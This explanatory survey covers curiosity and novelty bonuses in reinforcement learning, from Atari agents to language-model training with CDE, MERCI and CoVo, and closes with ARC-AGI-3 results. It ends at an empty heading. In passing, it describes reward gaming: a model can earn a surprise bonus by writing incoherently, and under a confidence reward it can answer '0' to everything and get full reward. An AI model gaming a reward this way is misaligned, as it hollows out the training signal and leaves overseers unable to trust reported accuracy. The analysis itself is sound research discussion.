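A well-known flaw of rewarding surprise is that it can attract an agent to random events it can't learn to predict. Suppose the agent's world contains a television, and pressing a button switches it to one of 30 channels at random. Let the bonus be −log p, another measure of surprise, where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened. Even a perfect model can assign each channel a probability of only 1/30, so every press gives a bonus of 3.4. A new corridor may give a larger bonus at first, but that bonus falls toward zero as the model learns what the corridor looks like. In the long run, the agent gets the most reward by staying at the television and pressing the button.

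Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this in a maze of nine rooms where the only reward was at a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television that the agent could control slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after long training. Pathak's method did little to prevent this slowdown, probably because it is meant to ignore noise that the agent can't affect, and here the agent's own action changed the picture.

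The same thing happened by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, researchers often have the game repeat the previous action at random. An agent standing at the edge of a room then can't predict whether its next step will take it into the adjoining room. When the RND researchers tried a prediction-error bonus, the agent went back and forth between two rooms.

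Rewarding learning progress avoids the trap because the model's error in predicting the next channel doesn't fall with more watching, so the agent earns no bonus. RND avoids it because f always gives the same output for the same screen, so f̂ can learn the outputs for all 30 channels and the bonus fades. Visit-count bonuses also fade as each channel becomes familiar. Static that never shows the same picture twice is harder for RND and visit counts, which work only if f̂ or the density model learns to treat all static alike.

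### Playing without a score

In the large study's main experiment, agents learned 48 Atari games and six other environments from prediction error alone, and the researchers used the game score only to evaluate them. The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agents, since this signal can reveal the task. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent that gets a point for every moment it stays alive will learn to score well.

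The curious agents scored higher than random play in about 75% of the Atari games with Pathak's learned features, and in about 70% with features from a random network. In Breakout, hitting bricks creates new and less predictable patterns, while losing returns the agent to a familiar starting screen, so a curious agent learns to keep playing. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

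But random play is a low standard, and the curious agents did worse than that in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In Pong, the agent learned to keep rallies going instead of winning points. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to a good score because game designers reward players for reaching new places. If so, curiosity might be much less useful in an environment that nobody designed to reward exploration.

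### Scores with a bonus

Adding a bonus to the ordinary reward produced the best-known results. Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count agent explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and reached 6,600 points in one run. RND did better still, and the table compares PPO with an RND bonus, with a prediction-error bonus and with no bonus.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
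| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

RND greatly improved results in three of the six games. In Venture, the agent without a bonus scored nothing, while the agent with RND beat the average human. In Pitfall!, neither agent found a positive reward.

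RND's exploration was still short-sighted. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door and is then used up. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the last two doors, giving up the immediate reward for opening easier ones. The exploration bonus was too small to make up for that loss, so even the best RND agents, which often visited 22 of the 24 rooms, finished the level only rarely and by luck.

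### The rest of the Atari games

These successes may reflect the particular features of Montezuma's Revenge more than the general value of curiosity. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added several bonuses to the same learning system, Rainbow, and compared them with plain ε-greedy exploration in 60 Atari games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was standard practice.

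On that game, every bonus eventually beat ε-greedy. RND and two versions of pseudo-counts all averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames, so RND was no better than the older pseudo-count method. On six other games known to be hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference overall, and ε-greedy was clearly better on Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt about as much on others. The scores after 50 million frames show how uneven the effects were.

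| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | Prediction error | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,790 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 951 | 991 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 12,156 | 320 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 5,037 |
| Battle Zone | 30,960 | 16,168 | 32,358 | 31,272 |
| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 61 | 62 |

Earlier in training, after 10 million frames, RND was ahead of ε-greedy in slightly more than half of the 60 games, about as many as expected by chance.

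Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games, in case poor tuning explained the earlier results. The bonuses improved on some of these games but still had little value elsewhere. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers suspect that Rainbow already provides part of a bonus's benefit because it replays surprising experiences more often during training, so it can learn from a rare success without repeating it many times.

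This is strong evidence against a general gain from adding a bonus to a good learning algorithm. It is weaker evidence against the full RND system, because the comparison used only RND's formula. The original system also estimated future game rewards and future bonuses separately, and let the bonuses carry over from one game to the next. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, acknowledged that such additions had been critical to RND's results. It also reported that on five of the six other hard games, the bonuses only matched ε-greedy and scored well below human level. These ties left open whether better exploration could solve those games.

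### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore (2019) showed that it could, without a curiosity bonus. Its developers included Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who also created novelty search. *First return, then explore* (2020) attributes earlier failures to agents forgetting how to get back to promising places and starting to explore before they have returned to one.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached and the moves that led to each. As *Go-Explore* (2019) describes, it repeats three steps:

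1. Choose a situation from the archive.
2. Return to it without any random exploration. In a simulator, this can be as simple as loading a saved game.
3. Explore at random from there, and add any new situations to the archive.

Once this process has found a high-scoring route, a second phase trains a network to follow it reliably.

The archive helps because the agent never has to repeat its earlier successes. If each room takes 30,000 random tries, as in the earlier arithmetic, reaching all 23 rooms beyond the first takes about 690,000 tries. Without the archive, the agent would need 23 successes in a row, which would take an expected 30,000^23 tries.

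According to Taïga and colleagues, the 2019 version scored 400,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The 2020 version beat human performance on every Atari game where earlier algorithms had not, and it made very large gains on Pitfall!. These scores aren't directly comparable with RND's, because loading saved games gives an agent an advantage that a human player or a robot lacks.

DeepMind reached a similar result with intrinsic rewards. *Agent57* (2020) introduced the first single system to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. The system combines a bonus for situations that are new within the current playthrough with an RND bonus for those new over the whole of training. It also learns a range of behaviours, from highly exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a controller learns which ones work best in each game. This helps because a bonus setting that works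 in Montezuma's Revenge can hurt in other games.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's results after 90 billion frames per game, which would take a person about 47 years of nonstop play. On the game Alien, Agent57 scored 3,094 points after a billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion, so its score at a billion frames was a poor guide to its peak. The paper's own agent, MEME, is based on Agent57 but has a different network and learning method. It scored 41,049 on Alien after only 200 million frames. On Asterix, it scored 861,781 after 200 million frames, more than Agent57 did after 90 billion. Learning more from the same amount of experience therefore made a large difference even for an agent that already had curiosity rewards.

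### Gathering evidence for a world model

More recent work uses curiosity to improve a model's predictions. In *WorldLLM* (2025), Levy, Colas and colleagues tried this with a language model's predictions about a small text game, where water makes seeds grow and grown plants feed animals. The game has no task, and its own reward is always zero.

Their system has three parts. One language model predicts the result of each action, with the help of hypotheses in plain English that the system puts in its prompt. A second language model proposes new hypotheses, and the system tends to keep those that make the observed events more probable. A small agent, trained by reinforcement learning, plays the game to collect more events. Its reward can be the surprise −log P, where P is the probability that the first model gave to what happened. It can also be a form of learning progress,

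r_int = |log P_old − log P_new|

where P_old and P_new are the probabilities of the same event under the previous and current hypotheses. The parameters of the language models never change, so any improvement has to come from the hypotheses and the evidence behind them.

To measure how much the choice of evidence matters, the researchers kept the models the same but replaced the curious agent with scripts that collected events in fixed ways. Hypotheses based on random play gave the best predictions of simple movement but the worst of how plants and animals grow, because most random actions just move the player around. A script that always went for the hardest events did not do well either. The best predictions came from a script that matched the mix of events in the test, and a script that moved gradually from plants to large animals did about equally well. Both the variety and the order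 of events therefore mattered.

A curious agent is supposed to find such a mixture without a script, but Levy and colleagues gave it considerable help. It got 3,600 practice events in every round, while the scripts needed only the 150 events that each method passed to the hypothesis writer. Learning progress on single events is also noisy, so in one version they averaged it over six event types they had defined by hand. Other researchers have added similar bonuses when training language models themselves.

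### A change of data or of objective

A curiosity bonus changes the objective, but most of its benefit seems to come from the data it leads the agent to collect. Burda and colleagues note that agents that learned from recordings of expert play have matched or beaten human experts on Montezuma's Revenge, though this training relied on a version of the game without random variation. Go-Explore got further by keeping a record of where it had been. In both cases, the agent could learn to play well without a reward for novelty once it had the right experiences. A bonus based on visit counts or RND also fades as the agent becomes familiar with the game, so the ordinary score matters more.

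A curiosity bonus that does not fade can interfere with the task. The television held agents back because the bonus rewarded surprise that taught them nothing useful. Once RND agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments remained rare in their experience.

In games like these, curiosity can raise the best score an agent reaches in any training run researchers could afford. In Venture, an agent without a bonus still had no points after nearly 2 billion frames, while the same algorithm with RND averaged 1,859. With unlimited training, the bonus would in principle only improve efficiency, because random play would eventually produce every possible sequence of moves. The bonus helped by supplying new data, as self-play did in Go, and it made little difference in games where ordinary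 exploration already supplied enough.

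## Curiosity rewards in language models

A language model in reinforcement learning generates its own experience, as an agent in an Atari game does, so it can't be rewarded for an approach it never tries, however well that approach would work. Several research groups have therefore added novelty bonuses to reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Their results are relevant to the dispute over whether such training can take a model beyond what its base model could do.

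### Why training narrows the answers

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of its attempts and by geometry in 1%. In eight attempts, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once by algebra but only an 8% chance by geometry. Most updates therefore make algebra more probable, and because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, geometry tends to become less probable. After hundreds of updates, the model may have stopped using geometry, even though it works just as well and might have been the only method to work on a harder problem.

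Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, which for a single choice of token is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Dai, Song and colleagues explain in *CDE* (2025) that a sharp fall in entropy during training, called entropy collapse, often means the model has settled on one way of answering too early. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), losing diversity on some problems also reduces it on others.

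A common remedy is to add a reward for high entropy. This reward depends only on how the model spreads its probability, not on which token it picks, so it doesn't single out confident mistakes. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have had strong results both with and without it. A novelty bonus is more selective because it rewards particular answers that differ from what the model usually writes.

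### Rewarding surprise

Dai and colleagues first tried to count how often the model had written each kind of answer, as agents had counted visits to rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. They turned the network's internal representation of each answer into a short code and gave a larger bonus to rarer codes. But most answers got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts barely distinguished them.

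Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), instead measures how surprising an answer is to the model that wrote it. For an answer of T tokens, the surprise is

B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The weight ω changes during training, α was 1, and κ was 3, so the bonus can't exceed a third of the task reward when ω is 1. The table works through four invented answers with that weight.

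| Answer | Typical token probability | Surprise | Bonus after the cap | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, expected | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct, surprising | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, expected | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Wrong, surprising | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

The cap ensures that a wrong answer always gets a lower reward than a correct one. Without it, nonsense could get a high reward because it is also surprising. A string of odd words with a typical token probability of 0.05 has a surprise of 3, so its uncapped reward would be −1 + 3 = 2, more than that of any correct answer in the table.

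In an idealised version of the training step, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(η × reward), where η sets the size of the step. Without a bonus, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers stays the same. With the bonus and η = 1, the surprising correct answer in the table becomes about a quarter more likely relative to the expected one at each step. Among wrong answers, the expected one loses the most, so the bonus also discourages confident mistakes.

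Even with the cap, the bonus can still reward an answer just for being unusual. Under plain GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers because they all get the same reward. With the bonus, their rewards differ slightly, and GRPO magnifies the differences by dividing by the rewards' standard deviation. One surprising wrong answer among seven equally expected ones would then get an advantage of 2.65, as much as a lone correct answer gets without the bonus. This could push the model to try something new on a problem it can't yet solve, or it could just teach the model strange wording.

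CDE also has a version for PPO, an algorithm in which a second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward from the text written so far. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, called heads, and used the standard deviation of their estimates as the bonus. The heads train on somewhat different samples, so they should agree about familiar text and disagree about unfamiliar text. The researchers proved that this disagreement is proportional to a visit-count bonus in a simplified linear setting. During training, disagreement fell over time and was lower on training problems than on new ones, as expected if it measures familiarity.

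The formula for the disagreement between heads contains the factor √((1 − ζ)/ζ), where ζ is the share of the data that each head trains on. This factor is zero when every head trains on all the data (ζ = 1). But in the experiments, critics with ζ = 1 did about as well as critics with ζ = 0.5, so the theory can't fully explain the gains.

Dai and colleagues tested both bonuses by training Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps on 17,000 mathematics problems. The surprise bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. The disagreement bonus, with 16 heads, raised PPO's average from 46.5% to 48.6%. Two heads made almost no difference, and using more than four added little.

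The surprise bonus improved results only when its weight was reduced during training. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. Reducing the weight gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the schedule. The best result, 50.6%, came from keeping the bonus strong early and then cutting it abruptly. The runs with a bonus improved more slowly at first and overtook the others later, so a shorter experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion.

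These figures show a higher average but are weak evidence about the ceiling. On the 2024 AIME problems, the share solved within 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, a gain of about two problems out of 30. Dai and colleagues report no results for more than 16 attempts, and in earlier studies base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. The bonus also preserved this difference, so the model's confidence could still help someone choose among several of its answers.

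### Counting lines of reasoning

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MERCI, a workable method for counting how often a language model reaches each state. A state is the problem plus all the text written so far. Each time the model reaches a state, MERCI labels it with the results of 20 coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1. It then trains a network f to predict the labels.

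Nobody can predict a coin flip, so the best the network can do is to output the average of all the labels a state has had. After one visit, the average for each coin is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After n visits, the flips partly cancel, and the expected square is 1/n. This gives an estimate of N(s), the number of visits to state s:

‖f(s)‖² / 20 ≈ 1/N(s)

The network is a second copy of the language model with a small added output, so it can treat two states as similar even if the wording differs. MERCI combines the estimates over the whole answer, then takes the square root. Taking the root at every token and adding the results would greatly overstate the novelty of long answers.

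MERCI also filters the bonus. In mathematics, it counts only the 30% of tokens with the highest estimates, drops isolated ones, and ignores irrelevant text such as code that the model can't run. Without the last filter, average accuracy on a single attempt fell from 42.2% to 38.9%, below the 40.5% that GRPO reached with no bonus. Stray code may work like the television in the maze, as something unfamiliar that doesn't help with the task.

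The filtered bonus then changes each answer's advantage A to

min(A + γ × A_novelty, A + 0.5 × |A|)

where A_novelty compares the answer's bonus with those of the rest of the group and is never negative, and γ sets its weight. The second term is the cap. It lets novelty raise a positive advantage by at most half and shrink a negative one by at most half. If every answer in a group is wrong, each A is zero and so is the cap, so MERCI, unlike CDE's surprise bonus, learns nothing from that group.

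Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 17,000 mathematics problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bird, a set of questions that the model answers by writing database queries. They compared MERCI with two standard algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. They kept Spider, another set of database questions, for testing.

| Test and number of attempts | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with MERCI | DAPO | DAPO with MERCI |
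|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one | 10.7% | 28.7% | 29.6% | 31.9% | 35.2% |
| AIME 2024, 256 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, one | 4.4% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| AIME 2025, 256 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Spider, one | 69.0% | 74.7% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| Spider, 16 | 94.6% | 82.9% | 85.6% | 87.2% | 88.5% |

MERCI raised single-attempt accuracy in every comparison in the table. On AIME with 256 attempts, the models trained with MERCI also did better than the model before training, as would be expected if MERCI raised peak competence. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the leads are just two to four problems. Blind guessing would solve about seven of the 30 in 256 attempts, so some of the difference could be luck.

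On Spider, by contrast, MERCI's bonus limited the damage from reinforcement learning but did not take the model past its starting point. GRPO lowered the share of questions solved within 16 attempts by 11.7 points, and MERCI recovered only 2.7 of them. Even the best of the trained models remained 6 points behind the original.

Zhang and colleagues stopped the GRPO runs in mathematics after 120 steps because longer training hurt coverage. When they continued plain GRPO to 260 steps, its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, but the average share of problems solved with many attempts fell from 65.8% to 61.6%. They compared this longer run only with MERCI at 120 steps, so the results don't show whether MERCI's bonus would prevent the decline or just delay it.

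### Other definitions of novelty

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* avoids the difficulty of comparing long texts by counting only final answers. A mathematics problem has a manageable number of plausible answers, so a program can keep an exact count of each and give a bonus to rare ones. One version counts answers over all of training, and another counts only those in the current batch of attempts. The batch version gave a better balance between accuracy and diversity in testing. The paper reports gains in pass@k at every k it measured, which suggests that the method improved more than average accuracy. But the method works only for problems with checkable answers that are few enough to count, and it treats two very different proofs of the same answer as identical. The experiments also did not include tasks with several turns.

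*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) compares answers by the model's own internal representations. If h is the list of numbers that represents a new answer, the usual measure of this kind is

novelty = √(hᵀ Λ⁻¹ h)

where the matrix Λ summarises the representations of earlier answers. In the simplest setting, an answer that points in a direction no earlier answer has taken scores 1, and one that repeats the direction of 99 earlier answers scores 0.1. The measure therefore works like a visit count for directions.

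Dai and colleagues thought this approach required too much computation for long answers and doubted that the representations distinguish one line of reasoning from another. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* argues instead that the representations carry rich information about what the model has written. The failed counting experiment does not settle the disagreement, because the short codes may have discarded the relevant differences.

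The paper also uses the measure without any training, to pick a varied subset from many answers. This may reduce the number of answers someone has to check before finding a correct one, but it can't produce an answer that the unchanged model would never have written.

By 2026 there were enough of these methods for Yang and colleagues to survey and compare their designs, but nobody had tested them on a shared benchmark. They criticise measures based on improbable tokens, including CDE's, because a model can raise its score by writing incoherently. Measures that consider the whole answer, such as MERCI's, are more meaningful, but it remains unclear whether they capture real differences in reasoning, since a model can write many versions of a solution that all follow the same plan.

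Some newer methods explore without a bonus. FR3E, inspired by Go-Explore, finds the points in an answer where the model was least certain about the next token and starts new attempts from there. Other methods build a tree of partial solutions and branch at uncertain points. As in Go-Explore, the model can explore from a promising point without having to reach it again by chance.

### Rewarding confidence instead

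Other methods need no answer key because they compute the reward from the model's own output. Intuitor uses only the model's certainty in its output as the reward. TTRL samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that match the most common one.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, looked for a better signal inside the reasoning. Their method, CoVo, divides each solution into steps and, after each step, measures the probability the model assigns to each of the final answers its attempts produced. They found that in a correct solution, the answer it ends with tends to become the most probable early and remain so, while in a wrong solution the most probable answer keeps changing for longer.

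CoVo turns this pattern into two numbers. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's own final answer is the most probable, and volatility measures how late in the solution another answer was still the most probable. If another answer leads at only the first two of ten steps, consistency is 0.8 and volatility is 0.1. If another answer leads at the third, sixth and ninth steps, consistency is 0.7 and volatility is 0.8. Solutions with the same final answer share a reward that combines the two numbers. In the formula used for training, volatility affects the reward only if it differs between those solutions, so the reward depends mostly on consistency.

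Zhang and colleagues then added a curiosity term that rewards steps to which the model assigns low probability, much as CDE does. They added it because CoVo has to compare different final answers, and earlier research had found that a model's answers can become more alike during training.

On 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.6% before training and 66.2% when it took a vote among four of its answers. CoVo training raised its score to 68.2% without an answer key, while GRPO with an answer key reached 67.4%, a difference of four problems. These scores come from a single attempt per problem, so they don't show whether training enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The voting result suggests that much of the gain may come from teaching the model to give its most common answer the first time.

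A reward like this helps only as long as the answers the model is confident in tend to be right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some problem 60% of the time and the right one 40%. A majority vote rewards the wrong answer, so training makes it more common and the next vote more lopsided. In Go, the result of the game corrects such errors, but here nothing outside the model does. In the extreme case, which Zhang and colleagues mention, the model answers "0" to every problem and gets the full reward without learning anything, because all its attempts agree.

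Longer training probably increases this risk. At first, many of the model's confident answers are right, so reinforcing them raises accuracy. Once its attempts at a problem all agree, that problem no longer provides a training signal. The remaining signal comes from problems the model is unsure about, where its preferred answer is most likely to be wrong.

Rewarding confidence is close to the opposite of rewarding curiosity. CDE gives an answer a larger bonus when its tokens were less probable, while a confidence reward is larger when the model was more certain. Both can improve accuracy because CDE adds its bonus to a reward for correct answers, whereas a confidence reward replaces that reward. CoVo can use both because it rewards confidence in the final answer and surprise in the steps leading to it. DACE penalises certainty on difficult problems and rewards it on easy ones.

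### Do language models explore?

Higher accuracy in mathematics doesn't show that a model explores well, so some researchers have tested exploration directly. In the game Little Alchemy 2, players combine elements such as water and earth to discover new ones, with no instructions and a vast number of possible combinations. People do well partly by favouring elements likely to open up many further combinations, a quality researchers call empowerment. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) used an agent that followed empowerment as its standard for good exploration, since earlier work had found that such an agent played about as well as people. A language model playing alone did about as well as an agent that combined elements at random.

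Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, looked for the cause inside the networks while the models played the same game. They found that the models represented uncertainty and the choice of elements in earlier layers, and empowerment only in later ones. They concluded that a model chooses a move before it has computed how many possibilities the move would open up. If so, the order of the network's computation may be part of the problem, and letting the model write out its reasoning before each move might help.

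*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates failing to find rewards from failing to use the ones already found. In one of its settings, Mistral Large fell short of the best possible result by 0.33, of which only 0.07 came from poor exploration. Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro explored better than a random agent, while nearly all the other models matched it or did worse. Models with lower scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test tended to explore less well, and every model did worst in mazes, which require long-range planning.

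The models in these studies are several generations old, so the results don't show how well current models explore. ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games, provides more recent evidence.

### Is the bonus a drive?

Curiosity usually means a lasting tendency to seek out information, but the bonuses in CDE and MERCI exist only during training. The best version of CDE removes its bonus before training ends, and MERCI gradually reduces the weight of its bonus after the first few steps. The bonuses affect the finished model only through its parameters. MERCI also led to shorter, more focused answers, which doesn't suggest that the model learned to seek novelty.

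The model also has little to find out about its surroundings in these tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent doesn't know what lies behind a door until it goes through. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the next state is always the existing text plus the token it just wrote. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to derive MERCI, because it means the model can be uncertain only about the reward. The bonus therefore encourages the model to try different solutions rather than gather facts about its surroundings.

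Levy and colleagues' text game comes closer to information-seeking because its reward leads the small agent playing it to observations that improve a language model's predictions. But only this agent learns from the reward, not the language models.

A bonus could still leave a lasting habit of exploring if exploration had succeeded often enough during training. Researchers could test this by comparing how a model trained with CDE or MERCI and the same model trained without the bonus play Little Alchemy 2. Dai and colleagues tested accuracy only in mathematics, and MERCI's developers only in mathematics and database queries, so their results don't show whether the bonus made either model explore more in an unfamiliar environment.

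## Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3 and a prediction about loss minimisation

*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, attributes the limits of language models to their training objective and proposes unfamiliar games as a test. The post concerns self-supervised learning, in which the training data supply the right answers, as the next token does for a language model. The author predicted that newer self-supervised models would barely improve at complex games they had never seen, even as they kept improving on ordinary benchmarks. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games from ARC Prize, have since risen from under 1% to over 60% in six months. This appears to contradict the prediction, although the games are simpler than the ones the author had in mind.

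### Learning every pattern

A model lowers its loss by learning any pattern that helps it predict the data, even if the pattern is useful for nothing else. If it trains on every recorded chess game, it learns how strong players win, but also how weak players blunder and which openings were fashionable in the 1960s. The author agrees that such a model generalises, but says that "it abstracts indiscriminately".

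To show how much of this is waste, the author compares the record of all chess games, which takes up several gigabytes, with Stockfish, which fits into 3 or 4 megabytes, about a thousandth of that. A network with limited capacity therefore fills up with unwanted patterns, and its peak competence in any one field stays low. People avoid this by ignoring most of what they perceive. For example, a seven-year-old learns from an addition problem but ignores a calculus problem. The author calls this "specializable intelligence", the ability to get good at particular things as the need arises.

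The size comparison overstates the waste. Stockfish gets much of its strength from search, which takes computation at every move but very little storage. Learning how weak players move also doesn't force a model to play like them. Some of the chess transformers that learned from weak players outplayed them, although they had trained on the objective the author criticises. The protein models are better evidence for the author's view, since the largest ones predicted natural sequences best but were worse than mid-sized ones at predicting the effects of mutations.

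### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

The author also relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, summarising it as a rule that improving on one class of problems makes a model worse at others. David Wolpert proved the version for learning in the 1990s, and it concerns a method's average performance over all possible problems, weighted equally.

A small example shows why no method can beat another on that average. Suppose four objects each have a label of 0 or 1, and a learner sees three labels and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 ways to label the objects. Whichever three labels the learner sees, exactly two of the 16 labellings match them, and those two differ on the fourth label. If the learner sees 1, 1, 1, for example, guessing 1 is right for one of the two and guessing 0 is right for the other. Every method is therefore right in half of the 16 cases.

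But nearly all possible problems are noise. The problems people care about come from a world where objects persist and similar things behave alike, so they are a tiny and unusual selection. One method can beat another on all of them and lose only on noise. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model has to get worse at chess as it gets better at writing.

The theorem also doesn't involve compute, so it can't support the author's conclusion that a general model must do worse than a specialist with the same compute. That conclusion rests on the argument about limited capacity, which is plausible for small networks but needs evidence. The theorem would rule out the author's own alternative as well. In a footnote, the author writes that people with enough time will outperform a random actor at any task. This can be true only of tasks that contain patterns to find, and the theorem's assumption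 doesn't hold for those tasks.

### The replies

A commenter objected that even a learning algorithm hundreds of times weaker than a human brain might learn more about the world than any person if it had enough extra data and compute. The author agreed in principle but suspected that current models are too inefficient for this to be practical, and admitted to having no proof. With that concession, much of the author's claim about a ceiling becomes a claim about efficiency.

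The commenter also pointed out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a weaker model could help train a stronger one by rejecting its mistakes. The author agreed, but only for cases where the judge has something specific and objective to check. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers also relies on checking being easier than finding, with a program as the judge.

The author and the commenter disagreed about what existing benchmarks show. When the commenter mentioned that language models could solve olympiad problems, the author replied that outsiders don't know which similar problems the models had trained on. A sufficiently new game would remove that doubt.

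### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, describes games that come close to this. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning, and has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The games use no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers tried not to make them resemble existing games.

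One of them, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it when it could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

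The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

level score = (h/a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is roughly the median among people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Official runs stop a model at five times the human median. A model can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, up to a cap. The paper's text puts this cap at 115%, as does *Schema* (2026), although the paper's printed formula would allow 132%.

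Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Completing only the first three at human pace earns 6/15, or 40%, and completing them with twice as many actions earns 10%. The final score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and withheld another 110. It uses 55 of those, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. These games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

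### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The table shows scores on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | March | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
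| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The March figures come from the paper's April revision. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.5% by completing only the first level, at human pace, in about one game out of 13. The best models were therefore making almost no progress at release.

On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's own way of managing the model's memory. ARC Prize's *Results* page has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, results can come from either harness, so these scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

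Other recent models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier puzzle benchmarks, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three benchmarks. For these models, progress on static puzzles has brought little skill at unfamiliar games, as the post predicted for all models.

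### The same model with a better memory

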